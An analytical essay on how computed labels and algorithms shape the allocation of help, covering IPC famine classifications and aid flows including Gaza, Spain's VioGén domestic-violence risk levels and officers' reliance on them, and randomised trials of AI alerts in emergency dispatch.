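E has six times as many people in need of urgent help as D, but D gets the more urgent label. The IPC publishes the numbers of people as well as the label, so a careful donor can see this, though not from the coloured map alone.

A famine classification requires more evidence. At least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished by weight for height, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from causes other than violence. In a district of a million people, that is at least 200 deaths a day. The Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts, checks any famine finding before the IPC publishes it.

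### Too many districts just under the line

Suppose a working group can't tell whether 19% or 21% of a district's people are in Phase 3 or worse. The cut-off is 20%, so the district is "Stressed" at 19% and in "Crisis" at 21%. One such decision can't show whether the group was biased. But across thousands of districts, the number at each percentage should change smoothly around the cut-off, because nothing about hunger itself makes 20% special. If far more districts fall just below 20% than a smooth curve predicts, the analysts have probably responded to the cut-off itself. Researchers who use regression discontinuity treat such bunching as a threat to their method, but here the aim is to measure it.

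Lentz and colleagues looked for it in 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. The IPC itself had approached the team in 2021 for an evaluation, according to UC Santa Barbara. Because most groups round to the nearest 5%, the data cannot show 19% and 21% separately. The researchers instead set aside the results near the cut-off, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and compared it with what the groups had recorded:

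| Recorded share in Phase 3 or worse | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of assessments compared with the curve | 46% more | 3% fewer | 15% fewer | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15% is about as large as the three shortfalls combined. Many people in the field expected the opposite. In interviews, donors and analysts had told the researchers that working groups inflate their figures to attract money, which would have produced a surplus at 20% or just above.

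If groups only marked down borderline districts, though, most of the missing districts should be at 20%, where the shortfall is small enough to be chance. Some groups may have marked districts down from 25% to 20% while others marked them down from 20% to 15%. The result also depends on the true distribution being smooth. The finding is more convincing because the researchers also predicted each district's share from its survey indicators, and those predictions had no bump below 20%. The bump therefore seems to come from the meetings rather than the households.

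The paper overstates this result in one place, where it concludes that 46% of the areas in Phase 2 probably belonged in Phase 3 or worse. The 46% is a surplus over the expected number of districts at 15%. If the curve predicts 100 such districts and the groups recorded 146, the surplus is 32% of the districts recorded at 15%. It is a smaller share of all Phase 2 districts, since most districts at 5% and 10% are also in Phase 2.

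The study's best-known figure comes from a different calculation, which used 1,849 of the assessments, covering 15 countries from 2020 to 2022. For these, the researchers had the survey indicators that the working groups had used. They averaged the shares of people in Phase 3 or worse that the indicators implied and got a total of 293.1 million people. The working groups had recorded 226.9 million, so on this measure the groups missed more than one person in five. Both totals count people again each time a group reassessed their district, so neither is the number of people who were hungry at any one time.

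An average of indicators can also be wrong. The IPC trains its analysts not to use one, and the case of Tete shows why. Lentz and colleagues still found a gap when they dropped each indicator in turn, which suggests that no single faulty indicator explains it. Several indicators could still overstate hunger together, and Lentz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the true number.

Several factors may explain the gap. Working groups may allow for food aid that is already on its way, although the researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where they found a weak relationship. Groups may also grow cautious when the data conflict, as their figures tended to fall further below the average when the indicators diverged more. Good local knowledge would produce the same pattern, because a well-informed analyst would discount an indicator that is far out of line with the others.

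Neither explanation accounts for the bunching. General caution would lower all the estimates without clustering them at 15%. The most likely explanation is that doubt and the cut-off act together, so that a group with mixed evidence settles on the milder label. The researchers roughly estimate that this explains only 4.3 million of the 66.2 million people in the gap, or 6.5%.

Whether analysts overstate or understate a crisis may depend on whom they answer to. The American emergency managers who were presented with hypothetical floods worried far more about failing to prepare than about preparing needlessly. IPC analysts report to donors who already suspect exaggeration, so the analysts may fear a false alarm more than a missed crisis. Lentz and colleagues suggest this motive, but they could not observe the meetings.

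### Does money follow the label?

A wrong phase matters most if it changes who gets help. Kim (*Hearing the Alarm*, 2026) tested whether a province's phase affects the aid it receives, using records of aid to Afghanistan's 34 provinces from 2017 to 2022. Nineteen provinces moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4, at different times. Kim compared the change in aid after a province's first move with the change over the same months in provinces that had not moved. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between provinces and of events that hit the whole country.

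Aid to the two groups had followed similar trends before the move. In the second month after it, the relabelled provinces received about $540,000 to $730,000 more than expected from the comparison. The effect then faded and was no longer statistically significant from the third month.

Over three months, the increase came to between $0.82 million and $1.11 million per province. The number of people in Phase 4 had meanwhile risen by about 107,000 per province, so there was between $7.64 and $10.32 in extra aid for each of them. Kim puts the cost of food at $2.94 a day, which is about $265 over three months. (The paper gives a monthly cost of $98, but thirty days at $2.94 come to $88.)

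The true response was probably larger, because Kim could count only aid whose records named a province, and just 658 of the 3,017 records did. The count would miss wheat that an agency bought for the whole country, even if most of it went to Phase 4 provinces. But if donors moved money from the comparison provinces to the relabelled ones, the difference between the two groups would overstate what the relabelled provinces gained.

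It is harder to tell whether donors responded to the label or to the hunger itself. Aid did not rise similarly after jumps in conflict deaths or food prices, or after severe drought, and Kim takes this as evidence that the label matters. That is reasonable, but none of these is a direct measure of hunger, and donors with staff in a province could have seen much of what the analysts saw. Comparing provinces just above and just below 20% in Phase 4 would be a better test, but 34 provinces are too few for it.

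Kim also could not study the line between Phases 2 and 3, where the bunching occurs, because 88% of the Afghan classifications were Phase 3 or worse. Neither study therefore measures how much aid a district loses when analysts record 15% instead of 20%.

At the top of the scale, aid workers and journalists often say that only a declaration of famine releases serious money. The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (2023), a brief from Tufts University, disputes this. Its authors, two of whom also sit on the Famine Review Committee, compared funding for a country in the four months before and after 16 declarations and warnings. Funding rose after seven of them and fell after nine. These are some of the cases:

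| Country and date | What analysts announced | Before ($ million) | After ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, July 2011 | Famine | 94 | 1,028 |
| South Sudan, February 2017 | Famine | 343 | 495 |
| South Sudan, December 2020 | Famine likely | 249 | 197 |
| Somalia, January 2017 | Famine projected | 202 | 570 |
| Madagascar, July 2021 | Risk of famine | 70 | 47 |
| Somalia, April 2022 | Risk of famine | 366 | 1,107 |

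The first row shows the best-known increase in aid, and no later increase has been nearly as large. The declaration was one cause, and another was an exemption from American counter-terrorism rules that had restricted aid to Somalia. Officials worked out the exemption at about the same time as the declaration. Two of the other large increases followed warnings, before any district had reached famine.

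These comparisons are good evidence against the claim that money comes only after a declaration, but they can't show that declarations have no effect. Donors fix most of their budgets long in advance, so funding rises and falls over the year for reasons unrelated to any announcement, and nobody knows how much would have arrived without one.

The Afghan and Tufts results are compatible, because a label can move aid within a country without increasing the total. The brief reports that agencies redirected resources within South Sudan after both announcements there. Donors had also reallocated roughly 71% of the Afghan aid in Kim's data from existing budgets. If the total is fixed, a wrong label on one district can reduce aid to another, which makes errors near the cut-off more serious.

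### The famine classification in Gaza

In its report of 22 August, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded that famine was occurring in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It expected famine to spread to the governorates of Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. The classification was "with reasonable evidence". According to FEWS NET (2025), an American early-warning network, this requires direct evidence that two of the three famine thresholds have been reached and a judgment that the third probably has.

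The third threshold was mortality. The working group could not reach a conclusion about deaths and classified the governorate as "at least" Phase 4, but the committee went further. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), a critique by one party to the war (COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), argues that a famine would have caused 100 to 200 deaths from malnutrition every day. It says that the figures from Gaza's health ministry were almost a hundred times too low for a famine, and that independent surveys also found mortality well below the threshold.

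The committee had no direct evidence of deaths at the required rate, as the critique says, but it already acknowledged this by using the words "reasonable evidence". The disagreement is over whether it was entitled to infer that rate. The ministry's figures are weaker evidence against the inference than the critique claims, because they appear to cover only deaths attributed to malnutrition, whereas the IPC's threshold counts all deaths except those from injuries. A starving child who dies of an infection counts towards the threshold but may not appear in the ministry's figures. The surveys are a stronger objection, since they were meant to measure mortality more broadly. Deaths also tend to lag behind hunger and malnutrition, so a low death rate in July would not rule out a much higher one in September.

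The two sides also disagree about how malnutrition was measured. Survey teams in Gaza had measured children's upper arms instead of comparing weight with height, and the committee applied the IPC's arm threshold of 15%. Israeli officials called this a lowered standard. The famine scholar Alex de Waal told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that Israel did not permit the surveys that would have produced better data. The 15% figure was already in the IPC's manual years earlier. A more serious objection concerns how the two measures relate locally, which analysts are also supposed to consider under the manual. According to the Israeli critique, the weight-for-height rate in the Middle East is only about 1.3 times the arm rate. At that ratio, a 30% rate by weight for height would correspond to 23% by arm measurement, not 15%.

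North Gaza may best show the risk of allocating aid by label. The committee judged conditions there to be similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but recommended no classification because it had too little evidence. As in Yemen, data were weakest in the places that agencies could not reach. A donor who allocated aid strictly by phase would have had no classification to use for an area where hunger might have been the most severe.

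The famine in Gaza had ended by July 2026, but the IPC still found crisis levels of hunger, according to AP's *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026). Reuters' *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements* (2026) adds that agencies were cutting aid for lack of funds. Halabi's *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (2026) reports that Israel rejected this IPC assessment too.

Some researchers want to change the mortality test. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* quotes the epidemiologist L.H. Lumey, who says that the thresholds were designed for rural Africa and not for middle-income cities. Lumey's group would rely on earlier signs of famine. The Tufts brief opposes lowering the thresholds, because a label that covered every emergency would no longer help anyone choose between them, and would prefer that donors act on warnings. This position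 seems stronger as long as donors do act, since the mortality test confirms a famine only after people are dying at a high rate, which is too late to prevent it.

### Machine forecasts and automatic triggers

Machine learning has so far mostly filled gaps in this system. The World Food Programme's HungerMap LIVE uses it to estimate how many people are eating too little in places without a recent survey. World Bank researchers have also trained models to predict future phases from past phases and data on prices, weather and conflict.

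A model trained on past phases learns analysts' habits as well as facts about hunger. If working groups often recorded 15% where the indicators pointed to 20%, the model will tend to do the same. A new working group might then take the model's output as confirmation of its own cautious estimate, even though both have the same error. Lentz and colleagues think such models can support analysts, but warn that crises change quickly and leave little data to train on.

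Kim's study gives a small example of why machine labels need checking. Many aid records did not state their purpose, so Kim trained a language model to pick out those for food security. It found 95% of them, but only 16% of the records it picked were for food security. Kim noticed the errors because some records were already labelled, and then added a keyword search to filter them out. Someone who uses a hunger forecast in a new war may have nothing to compare it with.

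Unlike a forecast alone, a trigger commits money in advance. Before the 2020 monsoon, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund agreed to pay for early action in Bangladesh if forecasts for the Jamuna river reached fixed values. The first trigger, for agencies to prepare, used a European flood model that forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and was reached on 4 July. The second, for them to act, used a five-day forecast from Bangladesh's own flood centre, and was reached on 11 July. Nobody had to decide in July whether the forecast justified the spending, because that decision had been made months earlier. The fund released $5.2 million, and UN agencies began sending out cash and supplies before the flood peaked.

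As with any binding rule, the people who choose the model and the threshold can be the ones who over-rely on it, and a mistake at that stage can affect a whole country. This happened in Malawi, whose government had paid about $4.7 million for drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays out when a computer model estimates that enough people have been affected. In 2016, after a severe drought, the model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, too few for a payment. The government itself estimated that some 6.5 million people needed food aid.

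The insurer investigated and found that the model assumed a slow-growing kind of maize, while many farmers had switched to a faster-growing kind, which the dry spell hit at a different stage of growth. It corrected the assumption and agreed to pay about $8 million, but only in November, seven months after the government had declared a disaster. The mismatch between losses and payments, which insurers call "basis risk", was an error of omission for the people waiting. Without Malawi's independent count of people in need, the figure of 21,000 might have stood.

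### Warnings that released too little

Somalia in 2011 is the opposite case: the warnings were right, but the money did not come in time. Early-warning analysts had been issuing alerts since the second half of 2010, as the rains failed, but the country received only $94 million in the four months before famine was declared on 20 July 2011. Researchers later estimated that the crisis killed about 260,000 people. The Tufts brief concludes that the surge of money arrived very late and that many people died as a result.

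Algorithm aversion probably doesn't explain this, because people had produced the forecasts and doubts about their accuracy were not the only major obstacle. Donors' counter-terrorism rules also made it risky to send aid into areas that the armed group al-Shabaab controlled. An automatic trigger would have removed the wait for a decision but left those rules in place.

Donors can respond to a warning alone, as they did in Somalia in 2017 and 2022. According to the brief, reserve funds were part of the reason the country escaped famine in both years. Warnings in Gaza had a more temporary effect. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* reports that the IPC warned of imminent famine in March 2024, and that aid rose from May to August, then fell again before the famine of 2025.

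An undisputed warning may also fail to prevent deterioration. In May 2026, the IPC identified parts of Sudan as at risk of famine. By October, according to the Food Security Portal, admissions for severe malnutrition had risen sharply in North and South Darfur, including in several areas the IPC had identified.

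## Spain's police risk levels for domestic violence

In most of Spain, a woman who reports violence by her partner gets a computed risk level before she leaves the police station. Each level carries compulsory police measures, so her level determines how closely the police will protect her. The system that computes it, VioGén, is probably the clearest working example of a computed label that determines how much protection a person gets. It started in 2007 and covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems.

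### From 35 answers to a patrol

A police officer interviews the woman and marks each of 35 risk factors as present or absent. The factors include whether the man has used a weapon, whether he has threatened suicide and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The software gives each factor a weight and adds up the weights of those present. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a Spanish group that examines algorithms, lists the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. A total of up to 9.353 meant "negligible" risk, up to 21.886 "low", up to 34.715 "medium", up to 45.284 "high" and anything above that "extreme".

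Since 2019, a second calculation has estimated the risk that the man will kill the woman. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), this calculation can raise the risk level automatically and flag the case to judges and prosecutors.

The current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the "negligible" level. The table shows the four that remain, with the number of active cases on 31 October 2025 from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025):

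| Level | Main police measures added at this level | Later reassessments due within | Active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days, or 90 if no court measures apply | 89,006 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace, escorts to court if needed | 30 days | 14,753 |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for a tracking device | 7 days | 988 |
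| Extreme | Permanent protection in person | 72 hours | 23 |

An officer may raise the computed level if she has evidence that the form does not cover, but she may never lower it. The 2025 protocol kept this rule and states that the system does not learn from new cases or change its cut-offs as it runs. Officials dropped the "negligible" rating partly because some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. Women who would once have received that rating are presumably now rated "low", so the change removes a misleading word but does not by itself bring them more patrols.

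The ministry's own protocol acknowledges that later assessments and protection depend largely on the quality of the first assessment, which comes close to describing the first risk level as an institutional anchor.

The level also partly reflects police capacity. When the developers set the cut-offs for the earlier version, they wanted few women in danger to be rated at the lowest level and most serious cases to be rated above "medium", but they also wanted caseloads the police could handle. A budget cut would not change anyone's level unless officials also reset the cut-offs. Eticas therefore goes too far in concluding that the system gives only as many "extreme" ratings as the police can afford, and that budget cuts would directly reduce protection. In Eticas' own figures, the share of active cases at "medium" or above rose from 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021.

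### Judges, lawyers and the case of Lina

Officers send the court a report with the level and the answers it is based on. After later reassessments, they have to inform the court only if the level has gone up. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025), María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, calls the level "one element" among others. She sometimes grants restraining orders to women whose level is "negligible" or "low", and sometimes finds no danger when it is "medium" or "high".

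Some judges have cited the level as a reason to refuse protection. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to court near Seville with a black eye, the day after VioGén had put her at "negligible" risk. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the level and her husband's clean record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later, and her family won a verdict against the state in 2020, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star. AlgorithmWatch describes a mother in Castellón who asked a court in 2018 to stop her husband's visits to their daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk "low", and the father killed both girls seven months later. Both judges also had other reasons, so it is unknown whether a higher level would have changed their decisions.

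The label can also influence people outside the courts and the police. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated "low" in January 2022, obtained a restraining order within days, but her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

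The most recent well-documented case is that of Lina, who lived in the town of Benalmádena. In January 2025, she told police that her ex-partner had been threatening her and had raised his hand as if to hit her. VioGén put her at "medium" risk. A court in Málaga refused her request for a restraining order. On 9 February, about three weeks after her report, she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her ex-partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his own key.

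The BBC reports that police had to follow up a "medium" case within 30 days and a "high" case within a week, so Lina died before her follow-up was due. The 2025 protocol requires the first reassessment of a "medium" case within 15 days, but nobody knows whether an earlier visit would have saved her.

It is also unclear whether anybody relied too much on the label. A senior Málaga officer who was not in charge of the case accepted that something had gone wrong with the assessment. But the BBC's account does not show whether the officer who took Lina's report had evidence beyond the form or considered raising the level. The court authorities did not let the BBC meet the judge, so it is not known whether or how much the "medium" label influenced the refusal.

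### What a 95% acceptance rate can show

Critics of VioGén often point out that officers keep the computed level about 95% of the time. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch and the BBC also date it to 2014, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* credits it to Eticas. Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024, but it is unclear from the article whether they had counted again. The only study behind it is therefore older than the homicide calculation and the current four levels.

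Even a fresh figure of 95% would not show whether officers use the system well. Suppose VioGén rates 1,000 women, 80 of the levels are too low, and officers raise 50 levels:

| | Officers raise the right cases | Officers raise cases at random |
|---|---|---|
| Levels raised | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 4 |
| Correct levels raised needlessly | 0 | 46 |
| Errors left in place | 30 | 76 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

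If officers choose at random which levels to raise, 4 of the 50 they raise will have been wrong, because 8% of all levels are wrong. The first group catches more than 12 times as many errors as the second, but both have the same acceptance rate.

The 95% figure means that officers changed at most 5% of levels, so if more than 5% were too low, some errors must have remained. But that comparison requires knowing how many levels were wrong, and a repeat attack does not necessarily mean that the woman's level was wrong. The ministry's Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) describes the rating as an estimate of probability. If "low" means a 14% chance of another attack, about 14 in every 100 women correctly rated "low" will be attacked again.

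The rules also increase the acceptance rate. Officers cannot lower a level they think is too high, and they cannot raise one that is already "extreme". Raising a level also commits colleagues to work they may not have time for. A Spanish police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. An officer who doubts a "low" rating might therefore leave it unchanged, and fail to protect the woman, because her station has no patrols to spare rather than because she trusts the software.

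The rate could also miss corrections that officers make by redoing the form. They may fill it in as often as necessary before the file goes to court, and only the last version enters the police report. An officer who disagrees with a "low" rating could look for further evidence or reconsider a doubtful answer until the form produces "medium". The final record would then show that she had accepted the computed level. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

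Eticas reads the 95% as evidence that officers defer to the system instead of using their own judgment. It also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload, but says it has no data on how this affected the women. The 95% does not establish over-reliance, though it is plausible, particularly where officers are rushed and few have specialist training.

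### Deaths among women rated "low"

The New York Times found the risk levels of 98 women in reports by a Spanish judicial agency on partner homicides. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) "negligible" or "low". This sounds as if the form were worse than a coin toss, but it means little without the number of women at each level. About 83% of active cases were at those two levels in 2024. If the level had nothing to do with the danger, about 83% of the deaths should have been there too:

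| | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active cases in 2024 | 83% | 17% |
| Deaths expected if the level meant nothing | 81 | 17 |
| Deaths in the judicial reports | 55 | 43 |

On these figures, women rated "medium" or above died at nearly four times the rate of women rated lower. The form seems to have distinguished more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. It may have done so better than the table shows, since women at the higher levels received more protection, which should have prevented some deaths.

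The ratio is rough because the deaths were reported between 2010 and 2022, while the 83% comes from 2024. In 2015, about 94% of active cases were "negligible" or "low", and using that share would raise the ratio to almost 13. Active cases are also an imperfect comparison because they show each woman's current level, not her first. The BBC reports that police in Málaga see nine or ten new "extreme" ratings a month, yet the ministry's count for 31 October 2025 shows no "extreme" cases in the province. Police reassess these cases within three days, so a woman may soon move to a lower level. A proper comparison would take everyone who received a given level and follow them for the same length of time.

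Killings are also rare at every level. The ministry says that 247 of about 814,000 women who reported violence since 2007 were later killed. If the 98 deaths are typical of the 247, and 83% of all women were at the two lowest levels, about one in 4,900 of those women were killed, compared with one in 1,300 of the rest. With so few killings in such large groups, police could not use any form to identify most of the victims without also flagging thousands of women who would not have been killed.

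Police may still be at fault for some of the "low" ratings that preceded a death. Eva Jaular's former boyfriend killed her and their baby daughter in 2021, after VioGén had rated her risk "low". Six weeks earlier, according to a police report, he had stabbed a knife into the sofa cushion beside her and said, "look how well it sticks". If the officer who accepted the "low" rating knew this, the case may well be automation bias. In Hemid's case, police may have neglected evidence that was easy to get. Neighbours and staff at her children's school told the New York Times that police had not interviewed them, though the school had seen signs of trouble. But officers cannot always see the danger. A woman called Luz was repeatedly rated "low" because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything.

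### The ministry's defence and the outside audit

The interior ministry objects to judging VioGén by homicides because some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and in others the killer was a different partner. These are fair objections, but the ministry also declined to give the New York Times the risk levels of the 247 women, which would have allowed a better analysis.

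Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the beginning, argues that it should be judged by whether it predicts new assaults. By that standard, the published results are reasonable. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a 2017 study by the developers, when a woman whose partner attacked her again was compared with one who suffered no new attack, the first had the higher score about 66% to 80% of the time. The equivalent figure for Virginia's sentencing form was 58%. The ministry says that 8% of women at "negligible" risk and 14% at "low" risk reported further harm. The rate rises with the risk level, as it should, but 8% is high for a level called "negligible".

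The homicide calculation is harder to assess. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Intimate partner homicide risk assessment by police in Spain*, found that it flagged 84% of the cases that ended in a killing and 40% of those that did not. Killings made up 19% of the flagged cases, but only because they made up about a tenth of the sample. If 0.03% of women who report violence are later killed, as the ministry says, the same calculation would be right about one flagged woman in 1,600. It could still help police decide which cases to examine more closely.

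The ministry claims that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. VioGén may have contributed, but Spain also passed a major law on violence against women in 2004, and police created specialist teams. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped develop VioGén and works for the ministry, told the BBC that violence becomes much less likely once a woman has police protection. If so, this supports giving women protection but doesn't show that VioGén allocates it well.

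Most evaluations come from people who work on the system. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit in 2018, but the ministry never took it up, so Eticas used court data and interviewed 31 women. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% did not know their risk level. One had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network and says they do not represent all users, but their accounts are good evidence that some of the answers recorded on the form are unreliable.

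The audit's statistics are weaker. Eticas studied 126 women who had reported violence before their partners killed them, and counted 71 as cases that VioGén had missed. But the court data did not include VioGén's levels, so Eticas counted a case as missed if the woman had no protection order, which only a judge can issue. This method would count Lina as rated "negligible" or "low", although her level was "medium", and Hemid as a woman whose risk VioGén had recognised, although her level was "low".

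Eticas also reports that VioGén systematically gives lower scores to women without children. In its data, 6 of 21 childless women had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. Here too, the figures reflect judges' decisions rather than VioGén's scores. With only 21 women in one group, a gap this large would also arise by chance about one time in ten.

López-Ossorio dismissed the audit by asking how anyone could interpret the data without access to it. He is right about the 71 cases, but his ministry controls access to the data.

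### Records that would settle whether officers over-rely

The ministry already has much of the necessary evidence. For each case, researchers would need every version of the form, the computed and final risk levels, any reason the officer gave for a change, and the witness statements and earlier police reports the officer could have consulted. Eticas recommends that officers write a justification whether they raise the level or keep it, which would make it easier to distinguish a "low" that an officer had considered from one that nobody had checked.

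Later attacks alone cannot show whether officers were right to override the computed risk level. If an officer raises a woman's level to "high" and the extra patrols keep her ex-partner away, the override will look unnecessary. It would be better to have specialists rate the danger in a random sample of old files, using only what officers knew at the time and without seeing the computed levels. Their ratings would show roughly how many computed levels were too low and how many of those low levels officers had raised. If officers had patrols available but left unchanged most of the levels that the specialists found plainly too low, they probably relied too much on the computed level. To confirm this, some officers would have to record their own rating before seeing the computed one.

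Researchers could also use the exact scores for a regression discontinuity study of the courts. A jump in restraining orders at the cut-off for "medium" would suggest that judges respond to the risk level or to the police measures attached to it. Researchers would first have to check whether scores bunch around the cut-off, since officers can fill in the form more than once. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

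## Trials and observation in emergency calls, warnings and relief work

Nobody knows what Spanish police officers would have decided without seeing a computed risk level. Two trials in ambulance dispatch come closer to answering that kind of question. In each, software produced an output for every case but showed it to dispatchers in only a random half. The difference between the halves measures how seeing the output affected the dispatchers, which is separate from how accurate the tool is.

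### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, a bystander may have to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives, so the dispatcher needs to recognise the cardiac arrest over the phone. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a car with a physician.

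Across 169,049 calls, the tool flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But the tool also raised more false alarms. Only 17.8% of the calls it flagged were arrests, compared with 55.8% of those that dispatchers identified.

Showing the alerts to dispatchers made little measurable difference:

| Confirmed arrests that the model flagged | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
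|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points in recognition could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But the trial could include only calls that the model flagged, and dispatchers recognised most of those arrests without an alert. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point decrease in recognition to a 7-point increase, so the trial doesn't rule out a large reduction in missed arrests.

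The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups. If the visible alerts taught them what to listen for, they would have done better on the calls with hidden alerts too, which would have shrunk the difference.

Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests even though the alert was on their screens. Blomberg and colleagues attribute this to dispatchers not complying with the model and suggest more training. The tool also did not explain how it reached its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert could check it only against the call.

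Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts. If they had heeded every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but they would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses to people whose hearts had not stopped, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Heeding every alert might still be the better policy, since an untreated arrest is fatal and the extra responses would have increased total emergency dispatches by only 2.7%. That depends on how many needless responses are justified to save a life, which calling the dispatchers averse to algorithms doesn't settle.

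The trial can't show whether dispatchers relied on the model too much, because the main analysis left out the calls in which this would have been visible. Dispatchers were shown 2,122 false alerts, and another 2,161 were hidden from them. About 64% of these calls got a full response anyway, perhaps because many callers were describing another life-threatening condition. If that share was higher when dispatchers could see the alert, the alerts caused errors of commission, but Blomberg and colleagues report it only for both groups combined.

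Errors of omission are even harder to find in this design. The model missed 15% of arrests, and a dispatcher might relax when no alert appears. During the trial, though, dispatchers had little reason to find the absence of an alert reassuring, since the software hid half of the alerts and was down for a quarter of all calls. They might find it more reassuring in routine use. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis of such a model's mistakes, which linked missed arrests to misleading descriptions of symptoms, language barriers and callers who reported normal breathing. Dispatchers probably find those calls difficult too, so alerts would tend to be missing when they most needed help.

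### Two patients and one ambulance

A Swedish trial found that software marking the highest-risk patient slightly improved dispatchers' decisions. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for it. The software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model was confident and in orange if it wasn't. In a random half of cases, it showed nothing. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose a patient. The researchers counted the choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst, or if the patients tied.

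Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the marking and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17 cases. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The team planned to include 1,500 cases but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. In pilot data, dispatchers without the tool were right in 65.3% of cases, so part of the gain may come from a control group that happened to do badly. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high and have "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

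Dispatchers can also rely too much on a model that improves decisions on average. In simulations before the trial, the model picked the wrong patient in about 30% of pairs. Because the software stored the model's choice even when it didn't display it, researchers can check how often the ambulance went to the wrong patient the model had chosen, and whether this happened more often when dispatchers could see the choice. Any increase would be the harm done by wrong advice, and the 5.8-point gain is net of that harm.

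The Swedish dispatchers may have followed the tool more readily because they were going to send the ambulance to somebody anyway, and the marking could at least help them choose between two patients who seemed about equally ill. In Copenhagen, heeding an alert meant committing a crew in response to an alarm that was usually false.

These are the only two randomised trials among the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues found in a search covering January 2021 to August 2026. Eleven of the other 16 built a model from past records, and none of these tested it on data from elsewhere. Most research on AI in dispatch is therefore about the tools, with very little about the dispatchers who use them.

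### Seattle's prompts on live calls

Michael Sayre, a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, is medical director of the Seattle Fire Department, which has used AI prompts on live 911 medical calls since December 2023. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti listens to every medical call. When it detects a caller with an apparently minor problem, it sends the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer to a nurse line in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation or a ride to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

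Seattle's prompts call for less help than dispatchers might otherwise send, whereas the Copenhagen alerts called for more. A dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt in Seattle may therefore delay an ambulance for someone who needs it.

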